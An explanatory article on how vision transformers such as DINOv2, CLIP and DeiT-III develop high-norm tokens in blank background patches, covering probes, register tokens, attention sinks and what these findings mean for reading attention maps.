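# How vision transformers store global image information in low-content patches, and what this means for saliency maps and security

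## How does a vision transformer read an image, and what is an attention map supposed to show?

A vision transformer is a neural network that processes an image as a sequence of small squares. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the design, which makes very few changes to the transformer that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for translating text. Vision transformers are now used as general-purpose image encoders. They turn a picture into a set of vectors, which other software uses to name the picture's subject, trace the objects in it or provide input to a language model.

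A vision transformer keeps one vector, called a patch token, for each square of the image. Most tokens describe their own square, but in many trained models a small number, mostly in blank areas such as sky or wall, hold information about the whole image instead. This surprised researchers because of how the network builds its tokens, and because they were used to reading its internal weights as a picture of what matters in an image.

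### From pixels to tokens

A colour photograph of a dog under an empty sky, 224 pixels on each side, divides into a 14 by 14 grid of 196 patches, each 16 by 16 pixels. (In general, an image of height H and width W gives HW/P² patches of side P.) Each patch consists of 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values. The network multiplies this list by a learned matrix to get a vector of 768 numbers in ViT-Base, 1,024 in ViT-Large or 1,280 in ViT-Huge. This vector is the patch embedding, the first version of the patch token. A name such as ViT-L/16 gives the model size (Large) and the patch size (16 pixels on each side).

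A transformer has no built-in way to tell where each patch belongs in the image, so the network adds a position embedding to each patch embedding. A position embedding is a learned vector specific to one place in the grid. These vectors start out with no information about the layout of the image. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that after training, patches close to each other had similar position embeddings, as did patches in the same row or column.

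The network then adds one more learned vector, the [CLS] token (short for "class"), to the front of the sequence. This token has no image square of its own. It collects information from the other 196 tokens, and its final value serves as the summary of the whole image. In the original model, a classifier predicts a label from that summary. Models trained without labels usually keep the token and its name.

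### What happens in a layer

The 197 tokens now pass through a stack of identical layers, 12 in ViT-Base and 24 in ViT-Large. Each layer performs two steps. If z stands for the tokens that enter the layer, then

z′ = MSA(LN(z)) + z

z″ = MLP(LN(z′)) + z′

and z″ goes on to the next layer. MSA is multi-head self-attention, the only step in which information moves from one token to another. MLP is a multilayer perceptron, a small network that transforms every token separately with the same weights. LN is layer normalisation, which rescales a token's numbers to a standard spread before each step. The "+ z" and "+ z′" are residual connections: each step adds its result to the token and leaves the old content in the sum.

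A patch token enters the first layer as a description of its square, and each layer adds to it. Under the two equations, the running total need not remain a description of that square, because attention can add enough information from elsewhere in the image to outweigh what was there before. The vector can also grow very large over many layers, because layer normalisation standardises only the copy that each step works on, while the residual connection carries the running total forward without normalising it.

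Attention itself works as follows. Three learned matrices turn each token into a query, a key and a value, which are all vectors. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key gives a score for how strongly the first should draw on the second. The formula of Vaswani and colleagues covers all tokens at once, with the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices Q, K and V:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

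Here d is the number of entries in a key. Dividing by the square root of d keeps the scores from growing as d increases. Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, so the weights are all positive and sum to one. The output for a token is the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its weight.

For example, suppose the image has only three patches, each key has four entries, and the [CLS] query is (1, 1, 1, 1).

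| Patch | Key | Query · key | Divided by √4 | e to that power | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog's head | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 |
| Dog's flank | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 |
| Sky | (1, −1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 |

If the three values are (4, 0), (2, 2) and (0, 1), the [CLS] token receives 0.67 × (4, 0) + 0.24 × (2, 2) + 0.09 × (0, 1), or about (3.15, 0.58), most of which comes from the dog's head.

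If the key of the sky patch changes to (2, 2, 2, 2), its scaled score rises from 0 to 4. The sky's weight rises to 0.84, while the head's falls from 0.67 to 0.11 and the flank's from 0.24 to 0.04, even though the keys and values of the dog patches have not changed. Because the weights must sum to one, a patch can lose nearly all its weight just because another patch's score rises, and a single very high score can make the rest of the attention map dark.

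A real model differs from this sketch in two ways. The [CLS] token also has a key and a value, so it attends to 197 tokens, including itself. Each layer also runs several attention calculations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own matrices. ViT-Base has twelve heads per layer. The layer joins their outputs and multiplies the result by one more matrix.

### Two kinds of map, and a probe

Researchers look inside vision transformers with two kinds of picture that are easy to confuse, attention maps and feature maps. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues, 2026) defines both. An attention map shows the weight that the [CLS] query gives each patch in the last layer, averaged over the heads and laid out on the image grid. A feature map shows, on the same grid, the norm, or length, of each patch's output vector before the final layer normalisation.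 The norm is the square root of the sum of the vector's squared entries, so the vector (3, 4) has norm 5.

A bright square in an attention map therefore means that [CLS] gives that patch a high attention weight in one layer, while in a feature map it means that the patch's vector is long. The same patches are often bright in both maps, but they don't have to be. The layer normalises each token before computing the keys, which removes most of the difference in length, and a key's score also depends on its direction.

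Neither picture shows what a token contains, so researchers use a linear probe to find out. They freeze the trained network, collect its vectors for many images, and train a linear classifier to predict some fact from them, such as the image's class or the token's position in the grid. High accuracy means that the vector contains the fact in a form that a weighted sum can extract, but it does not show that the network uses the fact. If accuracy is low, the vector may still contain the information in a form that a linear classifier cannot extract.

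### Why people came to trust attention maps

The case for reading attention maps as explanations rests on what Lappe and Giese (2025), in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, call the patch integration assumption, which holds that the global summary is an average of local patch features, weighted by attention. If that is right, the map shows which squares the summary came from and how much each contributed. The output of attention is a weighted sum, as in the arithmetic above, but this reading also requires that the value coming from the sky patch is still about the sky.

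The hope that attention would make models easier to interpret dates back to the original transformer paper, in which Vaswani and colleagues mentioned it as a possible side benefit. Dosovitskiy and colleagues later showed a few images in which attention fell on regions relevant to the label. *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021) provided much stronger evidence with DINO, a model trained on images without labels.

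DINO uses two networks with the same architecture, a student and a teacher. It cuts two large crops and several small ones from each training image and distorts them at random. The teacher processes only the large crops, while the student processes all of them. Training adjusts the student until its [CLS] output for one crop matches the teacher's output for another, so a crop showing only a dog's fur has to produce the same output as one showing the whole dog. The teacher's weights are a slow-moving average of the student's. The procedure uses no class names or object outlines.

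Even so, the last-layer attention of the [CLS] token traced the objects in the image, often quite closely, and different heads attended to different objects or parts. To measure this, Caron and colleagues kept the patches that together held 60% of the attention and compared the resulting mask with human-drawn outlines from PASCAL VOC 2012, a standard set of annotated photographs. They scored the match by Jaccard similarity, which is the area two shapes share divided by the total area they cover together. A small DINO model scored 45.9 out of 100. The same architecture trained on labels scored 27.3, hardly better than the random baseline of 22.0.

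The gap is large, but the figures come from the best head of each model, and 45.9 is still far from an accurate outline. The test measured only whether attention lands on objects, not whether the model's output depends on the highlighted patches. People could find the pictures convincing without knowing whether it does.

Other researchers soon built tools on DINO's features. One is LOST, introduced by Siméoni, Puy and colleagues (2021) in *Localizing Objects with Self-Supervised Transformers and no Labels*, which finds an object by comparing the last-layer keys of all the patches in one image. It links every two patches whose keys have a dot product of zero or more, then starts from the patch with the fewest links. That patch probably belongs to an object, because background patches resemble each other and usually cover more of the picture. LOST then gathers similar patches and draws a box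 around them. The usual score is CorLoc, the percentage of images in which the predicted box's overlap with a true box, divided by the two boxes' combined area, exceeds one half. On the VOC 2007 photographs, LOST scored 61.9, while a box taken straight from DINO's attention map scored 45.8.

*Self-Supervised Transformers for Unsupervised Object Discovery using Normalized Cut* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2022) introduced TokenCut, which raised the figure to 68.8. TokenCut treats the patches as a network of similarities and looks for the cut that best divides them into two groups. Wang and colleagues described DINO's [CLS] attention maps as noisy, which is one reason they used all the tokens. Both LOST and TokenCut assume that a patch token mostly represents its own patch. A background patch that resembled neither the sky around it nor the dog would be a strong candidate for LOST's starting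 point.

### The stronger model with the worse maps

Most of the evidence about odd background tokens comes from five families of models, which differ mainly in what they learn from.

| Family | Training signal | Training images |
|---|---|---|
| DINO | Agreement between [CLS] outputs for different crops, no labels | ImageNet, 1.3 million images |
| DINOv2 | DINO's signal, plus a task on hidden patches | 142 million curated images |
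| CLIP | Matching images with their captions | 400 million image–text pairs |
| OpenCLIP | An open-source version of CLIP's training | About two billion pairs for the main public models |
| DeiT-III | Class labels | ImageNet or its 14-million-image superset |

DINOv2 (Oquab, Darcet and colleagues, 2023) is Meta's successor to DINO. It adds a training task from an earlier method, iBOT, that hides some patches from the student and trains the student's tokens at those positions to match the teacher's. If anything, this should tie patch tokens more firmly to their positions.

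DINOv2 scored far higher than DINO on the standard measures. A linear probe on the largest DINOv2 model classified 86.5% of ImageNet's validation images correctly, against 79.2% for DINO. For segmentation, the task of labelling every pixel, Oquab and colleagues trained a single linear layer to predict a class from each patch token. They scored the result by mIoU (mean intersection over union), which is the Jaccard overlap ratio for each class, averaged over the classes. On ADE20K, a collection of annotated scenes, DINOv2 reached 49.0 and DINO 31.8. The largest DINOv2 has 1.1 billion parameters, many times more than any DINO model, but size does not explain the whole difference, because the Base version of DINOv2 still scored 47.3 and the DINO model that scored 31.8 was also Base-sized.

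DINOv2's patch tokens were better than DINO's for labelling pixels, but its attention maps were worse. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) found that the maps had isolated bright spots, many of them in empty background. DINOv2's features were also much worse for finding objects. When Darcet and colleagues ran LOST on them, CorLoc on VOC 2007 was 35.3, compared with the 61.9 that Siméoni and colleagues had obtained with a much smaller DINO model. DeiT-III and OpenCLIP had similar spots in their maps. Of the models that Darcet and colleagues compared, only DINO did not.

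## What did researchers find in the blank parts of images, and in which models?

The bright spots in DINOv2's attention maps coincide with unusually long token vectors. Darcet and colleagues measured the norm, or length, of every patch token at the output of a Base-sized DINO and of DINOv2-g, the largest DINOv2 model, which has 40 layers. DINO had no outliers. In DINOv2-g, most norms were between 0 and 100, but a small, separate group of tokens had norms roughly ten times as high. Darcet and colleagues set a cutoff of 150 and found 2.37% of the tokens above it, or about six in an image of 256 patches. They chose the cutoff by hand for this model and noted that it can vary between models.

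### Long vectors in plain places

In DINOv2-g, the norms of high-norm tokens begin to exceed those of other tokens around layer 15. These tokens appear only after about a third of training. Darcet and colleagues compared six sizes of DINOv2 (Tiny, Small, Base, Large, Huge and giant) and found high-norm tokens only in the largest three.

To find out which patches are affected, researchers measured the cosine similarity between each patch and its four neighbours. Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths, and it equals 1 when the vectors point the same way. The researchers took the vectors straight after the patch embedding, before any attention layer had moved information between positions, so the comparison reflects the image itself. The patches that later became high-norm tokens were very similar to their neighbours. A typical example is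 a square of sky surrounded by more sky. The network loses very little by discarding what that square looked like, because the squares around it have nearly the same colours.

High-norm tokens are also more common near the edge of the image, and at some positions more than 20% of tokens are above the cutoff. Darcet and colleagues attribute this to people photographing subjects in the middle of the frame, with background around them. In the official DINOv2 models, the affected positions also formed vertical stripes, which Darcet and colleagues traced to the training code. The code shrank the grid of position embeddings from 16 by 16 to 7 by 7 without the usual smoothing. With smoothing, the stripes disappeared.

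### What the probes recovered

A token's length alone does not show what information it holds, so Darcet and colleagues trained linear probes on the tokens of DINOv2. Two of the probes tested for local information. One predicted a token's position in the grid, and the other reconstructed the pixels of its patch.

The position probe was right for 41.7% of normal tokens and 22.8% of high-norm tokens, with average errors of 0.79 and 5.09. Reconstruction error was also higher for high-norm tokens, at 25.23 compared with 18.38 for normal tokens. The reconstruction result is more informative because high-norm tokens are mostly on plain patches, which should be easier to reconstruct than detailed ones.

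To test for global information, Darcet and colleagues picked one token at random from each image, either high-norm or normal, and trained a classifier to predict the image's class from that token alone. They did the same with the [CLS] token. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on eight of their fourteen datasets.

| Dataset | [CLS] token | One high-norm token | One normal token |
|---|---|---|---|
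| Aircraft (models of aeroplane) | 87.3 | 79.1 | 17.1 |
| Cars (models of car) | 91.5 | 85.2 | 10.8 |
| CUB (species of bird) | 91.3 | 84.9 | 18.6 |
| Pets (breeds of cat and dog) | 96.9 | 94.1 | 47.8 |
| Caltech-101 (varied objects) | 96.9 | 97.6 | 73.2 |
| CIFAR-10 (ten broad classes) | 99.4 | 99.3 | 97.1 |
| Places205 (types of scene) | 66.4 | 55.1 | 53.1 |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 86.0 | 69.0 | 65.8 |

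On Aircraft, a token from what is probably a patch of empty sky identifies the model of the aeroplane almost as well as the network's summary token, while a random normal token mostly fails. The result depends little on which token is chosen, since the standard deviation across random choices was only half a point for both kinds.

High-norm tokens have the largest advantage over normal tokens where the classes are variants of one kind of object. A normal token from a wing may be enough to identify an aeroplane, but telling one model from another probably takes details from several places. On CIFAR-10, almost any token is enough. This explanation doesn't account for the ImageNet results, because ImageNet also has many closely related classes, including many breeds of dog, yet a high-norm token is only 3.2 points better than a normal one there and 17 points worse than [CLS]. Darcet and colleagues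 did not explain the difference.

### The storage hypothesis

Darcet and colleagues proposed that large models, if they train for long enough, learn to recognise redundant patches and use their tokens to "store, process and retrieve global information". They considered this a problem only because it happens inside patch tokens, which makes the model lose local information that tasks such as segmentation need.

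The probes best support the claim that high-norm tokens contain information about the whole image, since a linear classifier can predict the image's class from one of them. Attention spreads information across all tokens, so normal tokens also contain some of it, though less. A classifier given one normal token already reaches 65.8% accuracy on ImageNet.

The scores are weaker evidence of lost local information than they appear. Darcet and colleagues trained one probe for each local task and compared its results on normal and high-norm tokens. If the training tokens came in their natural proportions, nearly 98% of them were normal, and the probe would have been fitted mainly to those. It could then fail on a vector ten times as long even if that vector still held the position in some other form. A probe trained only on high-norm tokens would be a fairer test. Some position information certainly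 remains, since the probe was right 22.8% of the time on high-norm tokens, while random guessing on a 16 by 16 grid would be right 0.4% of the time. Some of that score could come from the tokens' tendency to be near the edge, which makes their positions easier to guess.

The normal tokens used for comparison were chosen at random, so they often come from the object itself, while high-norm tokens come mostly from the background. This makes the classification result more impressive, because the high-norm tokens did better despite their worse locations, but it also makes the position result harder to interpret. The best comparison would be with normal tokens from equally plain patches, which Darcet and colleagues did not report.

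None of the probes tests processing or retrieval, because a probe cannot show that later layers use the information it reads. Testing that would require changing the token and checking whether the output changes. One observation by Darcet and colleagues is some evidence against such use in OpenCLIP. When they ran the object-finding method LOST on that model, the outliers were plainly visible in the keys and queries but not in the values. Attention passes only values to other tokens, so at that point in the network the outliers attract attention without passing on anything visibly unusual.

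Indirect evidence suggests that the network uses these tokens. When Darcet and colleagues trained DINOv2 with register tokens, extra tokens that don't correspond to any image square, the high norms appeared in the registers instead of the patches. On the Aircraft dataset, one register gave 71.1% accuracy, close to the 73.3% from a high-norm patch token in the same kind of model without registers. So the network still forms tokens like these when it doesn't need to use image patches for them. How it uses them remains an open question, and later researchers dispute how much of their content depends on the image at all.

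Darcet and colleagues found no artifacts in DINO or in a masked autoencoder (MAE), a model that learns by reconstructing the pixels of hidden patches. They suggested that MAE lacks them because its training objective is purely local and does not require a summary of the image, but they could not fully determine which aspects of training produce the outliers.

### What a second team could reproduce

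Baxevanakis and colleagues repeated these experiments in 2026 on a wider range of published models. They measured norms on 5,000 ImageNet photographs and trained their own probes. For each model, they labelled the 2% of tokens with the highest norms as outliers and the rest as normal. Each cell in the table below gives the result for normal tokens, then for outliers.

| Model | Position accuracy (%) | Pixel error | ImageNet accuracy from one token (%) |
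|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-g | 45.5 / 7.6 | 337 / 926 | 50.0 / 68.3 |
| OpenCLIP-B | 6.8 / 8.2 | 573 / 984 | 59.2 / 69.5 |
| DeiT-III-M | 7.5 / 7.1 | 801 / 1,506 | 69.2 / 79.0 |
| DINOv2-S | 28.1 / 19.2 | 383 / 522 | 55.6 / 57.0 |
| Swin-S | 19.4 / 13.4 | 3,945 / 3,687 | 74.1 / 76.2 |
| PVT-b2 | 37.8 / 100.0 | 3,826 / 5,132 | 69.3 / 63.5 |

Baxevanakis and colleagues reproduced all the findings for DINOv2-g, the main model in the original work. The high-norm tokens sat on patches that resembled their neighbours, did badly on both local tasks and did better than normal tokens at classification. They lost more position information than in the original, and their advantage on ImageNet was 18 points instead of 3. The advantage grew almost entirely because the normal tokens' accuracy fell from 65.8% to 50.0%, while the high-norm tokens' accuracy stayed within a point of the original figure. Baxevanakis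 and colleagues used only images with at least one outlier and a different training procedure, so the small gap that Darcet and colleagues found on ImageNet may be due more to their set-up than to the tokens.

No single size threshold predicts high-norm tokens across model families. Baxevanakis and colleagues tested the claim that these tokens are a feature of models with more than 300 million parameters, and found them in smaller models as well. OpenCLIP-B has at least as many as the much larger OpenCLIP-H. Darcet and colleagues had based their original size comparison on DINOv2 and had already seen outliers in Base-sized OpenCLIP and DeiT-III models, so the new result corrects a common reading of their paper more than the paper itself. Size does seem to matter within DINOv2, where Baxevanakis and colleagues found clean feature maps in the Small and Base versions.

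The evidence for high-norm tokens is weaker in DeiT-III-S, the smallest DeiT-III model, than in OpenCLIP-B. The norms in OpenCLIP-B form two distinct groups, as they do in DINOv2-g. In DeiT-III-S they form one lopsided group, mostly between 200 and 900 with a tail that reaches 1,400, and the feature maps look grainy all over instead of having a few bright spots. Whether the tokens in the tail count as high-norm depends partly on the definition.

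Baxevanakis and colleagues concluded that high-norm tokens hold little local information in the smaller models too. Their pixel errors support this, but their position scores do not. In OpenCLIP-B, high-norm tokens gave the correct position slightly more often than normal ones, but their average miss was 6.38 patches, worse than the 5.35 from always guessing the centre of the image. In DeiT-III-M, high-norm tokens were right slightly less often but missed by less. The differences are small because even normal tokens in these two models retain little about their position. DINOv2's normal tokens do far better, which Baxevanakis and colleagues attribute to its training task on hidden patches.

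### The trouble with the top 2%

A rule that labels the 2% of tokens with the largest norms as outliers will find outliers in any model. This does little harm for DINOv2-g, where the true share is close to 2%. DINOv2-S has no separate group of high-norm tokens, so the rule just labels the top 2% of a single ordinary group.

Baxevanakis and colleagues knew that DINOv2-S had no artifacts and included it for contrast. It works well as a control for two of the tests. Image classification using the labelled tokens is only 1.4 points better than with the others, compared with 18.3 points in DINOv2-g. The labelled tokens are also less similar to their neighbours than normal patches are, rather than more.

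In the local tests, the labelled tokens in DINOv2-S have about a third lower position accuracy and 36% higher pixel error, even though nothing suggests that the model has put these tokens to another use. So an above-average norm goes with some loss of local information even in an ordinary model. The drop in DINOv2-g is much larger, with position accuracy falling to a sixth and pixel error nearly tripling, and the DINOv2-S control does not account for it. When a model's drop is modest, however, poor local scores are weak evidence that it has repurposed any tokens.

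The rule can also miss high-norm tokens. If 5% of a model's tokens are truly high-norm, the rule puts more than half of them in the normal group, which makes the two groups look more alike than they are. A cutoff in the gap between two groups of norms, as in the original study, avoids both problems. It has to be set separately for each model, and if there is no gap, it is sensible to conclude that the model has no high-norm tokens.

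### A bright spot in one map and not in the other

Darcet and colleagues used "artifact", "outlier" and "high-norm token" interchangeably. Baxevanakis and colleagues objected that the terms are interchangeable for DINOv2-g, whose attention maps and feature maps look nearly identical, but not for other models. They gave the example of DINOv2-L, where in some images one patch dominates the attention map but looks ordinary in the feature map. They proposed calling such a patch a high-attention token and keeping "high-norm" for tokens that stand out in the feature map.

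The distinction is sound, because the network normalises tokens before computing their keys, but DINOv2-L is a poor example of it. In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) noticed that the highest patch norm in DINOv2 drops in the last layer. This makes outliers hard to tell from normal patches there, so they looked for outliers one layer earlier.

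Ma, Garg and Lucey (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing*, ran DINOv2-L on 100 photographs from VOC 2007 and used human-drawn outlines to separate objects from background. They selected the background patches that received more [CLS] attention in the last layer than any patch on an object, without using the tokens' norms (lengths). After the second-to-last block, the selected tokens had an average norm of 523, compared with 54 for the rest of the background and 57 for objects. They also received 29% of the [CLS] token's attention, while all the object patches together received 42%.

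In DINOv2-L, the high-attention tokens also have high norms on average, until the last block reduces them. The attention map from the last block should be compared with norms at the output of the second-to-last block, because the last block computes its attention from those vectors. Baxevanakis and colleagues compared it with norms from the final output, after the last block had changed the tokens, which probably accounts for most of the mismatch they saw.

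Ma and colleagues report broadly similar trends in DINOv2-g and OpenCLIP-L. However, their definition includes only background patches, so it cannot show whether such tokens tend not to appear on objects.

Determining whether a model has high-norm tokens requires checking token norms at several layers. A clean feature map at the output does not rule them out in earlier layers, and a single bright spot in an attention map does not prove that one exists.

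### Transformers with a different layout

The models discussed so far keep the same grid of patches in every layer. Baxevanakis and colleagues also tested two hierarchical designs. Swin restricts attention to small windows and shifts them from layer to layer. PVT (Pyramid Vision Transformer) merges patches in stages, so its last grid is only 7 by 7. Neither has a [CLS] token, and both average their final patch tokens to summarize the image.

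Long tokens appeared in both Swin and PVT-b2, in models with fewer than 90 million parameters, so a model doesn't need a [CLS] token to produce them. But these tokens do not fit the storage hypothesis well. In Swin, they form clusters on coherent regions of the image instead of isolated spots, and they are only marginally more similar to their neighbours than other patches are. In PVT-b2, there is no meaningful difference in similarity between long tokens and other patches.

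The probes gave different results for the two designs. In Swin-S, probes on long tokens predicted position less accurately than probes on other tokens, but were slightly better at reconstructing pixels and at classification. In PVT-b2, probes on long tokens were worse at reconstructing pixels and also at classification, where they scored 63.5% against 69.3% for other tokens. If the long tokens stored global information, they should have improved classification.

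A probe also predicted the position of PVT-b2's long tokens with 100% accuracy. Baxevanakis and colleagues attribute this to the model's use of convolutions (filters that combine neighbouring patches) to preserve the layout of the image. They found that the probe was more accurate on longer tokens. The perfect score could also arise if the long tokens nearly always fall in the same cell of the final grid. That grid has 49 tokens, so the top 2% amounts to about one per image, and a probe could get a perfect score by giving the same answer for every long token. Counting how often long tokens fall in each cell would show whether this happened.

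High-norm background tokens also appear in Vision Mamba, an image model that replaces attention with a running state, which it updates as it scans through the patches. *Mamba-R* (2024) reports that these tokens are more widespread than in vision transformers and have even higher norms. They are rich in class information. The average of the highest-norm 5% of tokens gave 81.0% accuracy on ImageNet, almost the same as the average of all tokens. The low-norm tokens gave 79.3%, which shows that they held global information too.

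*Norm or Direction?* (2026) covers VMamba, a related model, and separates a token's norm (the length of its vector) more clearly from the information it carries. Background tokens still had high norms in a version of VMamba retrained without the scanning mechanism, so the scan cannot be the only cause. The directions of tokens all over the image carried the information about its class, and a high norm did not necessarily mark the patches that showed the object. In these models, at least, a high norm in a background token does not by itself show that the network has stored something special there.

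### Image generators

A diffusion transformer produces an image by starting from random noise and removing it over many steps. At each step it has to make a prediction for every patch, so it has much less freedom to use patches for storing global information than a recognition model, whose training may depend mainly on a single summary of the image.

In *Registers Matter for Pixel-Space Diffusion Transformers*, Starodubcev, Sudakov and colleagues (2026) found no high-norm patch tokens in the diffusion transformers they trained on ImageNet. The norms were nearly uniform across patches, both in models that generate pixels directly and in models that generate a compressed version of the image. But when they added register tokens, some registers had very high norms. They argue that the network benefits from a few high-norm tokens but cannot use patch tokens for this, because every patch counts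 towards the training loss. This explanation fits the absence of artifacts in MAE.

They also examined large text-to-image models that other groups had released. In Stable Diffusion 3.5, Qwen-Image and Z-Image, the long vectors were among the text tokens, which these models process together with the image. FLUX and PixArt-α had long image tokens in some middle layers, but their lengths returned to normal before the output.

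Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *Taming Outlier Tokens in Diffusion Transformers*. They studied a generator that produces the output tokens of a pretrained vision transformer, which a decoder then turns into pixels. With SigLIP2, an encoder trained on images and text, they found severe outliers in the encoder's last few layers and more outliers in the generator's middle layers.

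Both groups saw long patch tokens in the middle layers of some generators, and they disagree mainly about how common this is. The choice of encoder probably explains part of the disagreement, because a generator that learns to imitate an encoder's tokens also has to imitate its outliers. This would explain why Wu and colleagues saw fewer outliers in a generator based on a DINOv2 encoder with register tokens than in one based on DINOv2 without them.

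Wu and colleagues also tested whether the outliers do harm only because their extreme values dominate the training loss. They left the 0.1% of tokens with the highest norms out of the loss. Image quality got slightly worse. FID, which measures the distance between generated and real images (lower is better), rose from 5.89 to 6.06. They concluded that the harm comes from the local information missing from those patches, which ignoring the tokens cannot restore.

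In *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers*, Wu and Summa (2026) studied attention in text-to-image models instead of norms. They looked for attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a large share of attention regardless of the other tokens' queries. In Stable Diffusion 3, they found that these are mostly text tokens. They then blocked the most-attended token in every head of a middle layer and generated images for 553 prompts. The images matched their prompts as well as before, but blocking these tokens changed the images about six times as much as blocking the same number of random tokens.

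*Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a different result for Qwen-Image, which wraps each prompt in a chat template that places five formatting tokens after the user's words. On short prompts, those five tokens received 19% of the attention from image tokens, while the words of the prompt received less than 5%. The formatting tokens also carried the identity of the requested object. The apple in the test prompt disappeared from the picture when Li and colleagues stopped the formatting tokens from attending to the image tokens in the first two blocks, but it stayed when they stopped those tokens from attending to the prompt.

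This does not directly contradict Wu and Summa, since the models and the interventions were both different. Li and colleagues cut off information to the formatting tokens, while Wu and Summa blocked attention to one token per head in at most three layers. But it does mean that researchers cannot assume an attention sink is useless or essential without testing it in the model concerned. Qwen-Image's formatting tokens are also the closest parallel in these generators to DINOv2's sky patches, because both have almost no content of their own but hold information about the picture's subject.

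Only one study has tried to use the contents of high-norm tokens from recognition models to generate images. In *Test-Time Registers as Global Priors for Tokenized Image Generation*, Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026) extracted the features behind these tokens from pretrained vision transformers and gave them to a separate image generator as a summary of the scene. FID improved slightly, from 20.5 to 20.1.

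### Robot policies

Robots that take instructions often use a vision transformer to process their camera images, so their models can also store global information in low-content patches. Models with register tokens normally discard them at the output. In *RetoVLA* (2025), the policy (the network that chooses a robot's actions) instead passes them to its movement-planning component as a summary of the whole scene.

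Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues (2026), in *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks*, came across the problem while debugging a policy that controls a simulated robot with three cameras. They mapped which parts of the images the policy attended to when choosing an action. The maps were of little help because a handful of grid cells were bright in the images from every camera, whatever the robot was doing. The twelve brightest cells received 31.9% of the attention given to the images.

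Larchenko and colleagues traced this to the position embeddings of the image encoder, an earlier version of SigLIP2. Most of these embeddings had a norm of around 22, but the one for the worst cell had a norm of 313. The team identified this as the artifact that Darcet and colleagues had described. However, these vectors are already long when they enter the network, whereas those in the earlier work became long in the middle layers. The same cells are also affected whether they show a blank wall or the object the robot is reaching for. The team did not probe what the tokens contained, so it is unknown whether they hold global information.

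The researchers replaced the faulty position embeddings with the average of their neighbours and used the old values to initialise register tokens. Afterwards, the attention maps followed the objects and the robot's grippers. This made debugging easier, but the researchers did not test the change separately and had no evidence that it made the robot succeed more often.

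## Do these tokens hold facts about the image or a fixed signal?

Researchers disagree about what high-norm tokens do. Darcet and colleagues described them as storing information about the image, because probes could predict an image's class from a single token. Others argue that the tokens are nearly the same for every image and act as a constant in the network's calculations.

The second reading starts from the rule that attention weights must sum to one, so an attention head must assign all its attention even when it has nothing useful to add to a token. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, describes this as a widely discussed explanation of attention sinks. If one token has a key that attracts attention and a value that hardly depends on the image, the head can put its spare attention there. The head's output is then either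 close to zero or a fixed vector, which works like the bias b in y = Wx + b and stays the same whatever x is.

### Constants in language models, and then in vision models

The first evidence for a fixed signal came from language models. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) called an activation (one of the numbers in a token's vector) massive if its size was above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median. In Meta's language model LLaMA2-7B, a short sentence produces roughly 40,000 activations at each layer, and at most four of them are massive. These always occur in the same two coordinates of the vector, on the first token and on the first full stop or line break.

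The largest massive activation in the language model averaged 2,557 over 100 texts, with a standard deviation of only 141. Sun and colleagues changed the massive activations in one early layer and ran the rest of the model as usual. Setting them to zero cut average accuracy on five benchmarks from 68.95% to 36.75%, while setting them to their average values gave 68.94%. The model depends on these activations being present, but not on how they vary from text to text.

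In later layers, the tokens with massive activations attract most of the attention and pass nearly the same vector to every other token. If the model develops them because it needs a bias, it should stop doing so when it has one already. Sun and colleagues tested this by training a small GPT-2 model with one extra learned key k′ and value v′ in each head, which belong to no token:

Attention(Q, K, V; k′, v′) = softmax(Q[Kᵀ k′] / √d) [V; v′]

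This model performed as well as a standard GPT-2 and developed no massive activations.

Sun and colleagues also found massive activations in the Large versions of CLIP and DINOv2, though not in MAE. They appeared in the same coordinates across images but on different patches. In CLIP, setting the two largest to zero lowered accuracy significantly, while setting them to their averages made almost no difference. This shows that those few values can act as constants, but the experiment did not test the token's other thousand or so coordinates.

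Their experiment on register tokens does test whole tokens. They took versions of DINOv2 trained with four registers and replaced every register, at the output of every layer, with its average over 10,000 ImageNet images. This removed everything in the registers that depended on the image. ImageNet accuracy changed by at most 0.2 points in all four model sizes and stayed at 87.0% in the largest. The original registers may still have held facts about each image, but the network could classify the images without the original registers, perhaps because the [CLS] token and the patches supplied the same facts.

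### One direction for every image

Wang, Zhang and Salzmann (2024) found in *SINDER* that high-norm patch tokens point in nearly the same direction in every image. They ran DINOv2-g on 500 ImageNet photographs. High-norm tokens from the same image were 3.1 degrees apart on average, compared with 72.8 degrees for patch tokens in general. When they averaged the high-norm tokens within each image, the averages for different images were only 5.5 degrees apart. They concluded that these tokens "primarily contain no input information, regardless of local or global".

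If the direction does not depend on the image, the network's weights alone should be enough to calculate it. Wang and colleagues took this idea from the power method, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the same matrix. Suppose a matrix doubles a vector's first coordinate and leaves the second unchanged. After ten multiplications, (1, 3) becomes (1024, 3) and (1, −2) becomes (1024, −2). Both vectors are now long and almost parallel, though they started in very different directions.

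The layers of a vision transformer are nonlinear and have different weights, so Wang and colleagues approximated each one with its own matrix. To do this, they assumed that the input has only one token, x. Softmax over a single score always gives 1, so attention returns the token's own value vector.

1. In the attention step, layer normalisation subtracts the mean and multiplies by learned weights. (Wang and colleagues ignored its division by the standard deviation.) The value matrix, the output matrix and a learned scaling follow. All of these are linear, so the step becomes Ax + b.
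2. The MLP is not linear. Wang and colleagues put 100,000 random vectors through its nonlinear part and found the matrix that best reproduced the results. With this matrix, the step becomes Cx + d.
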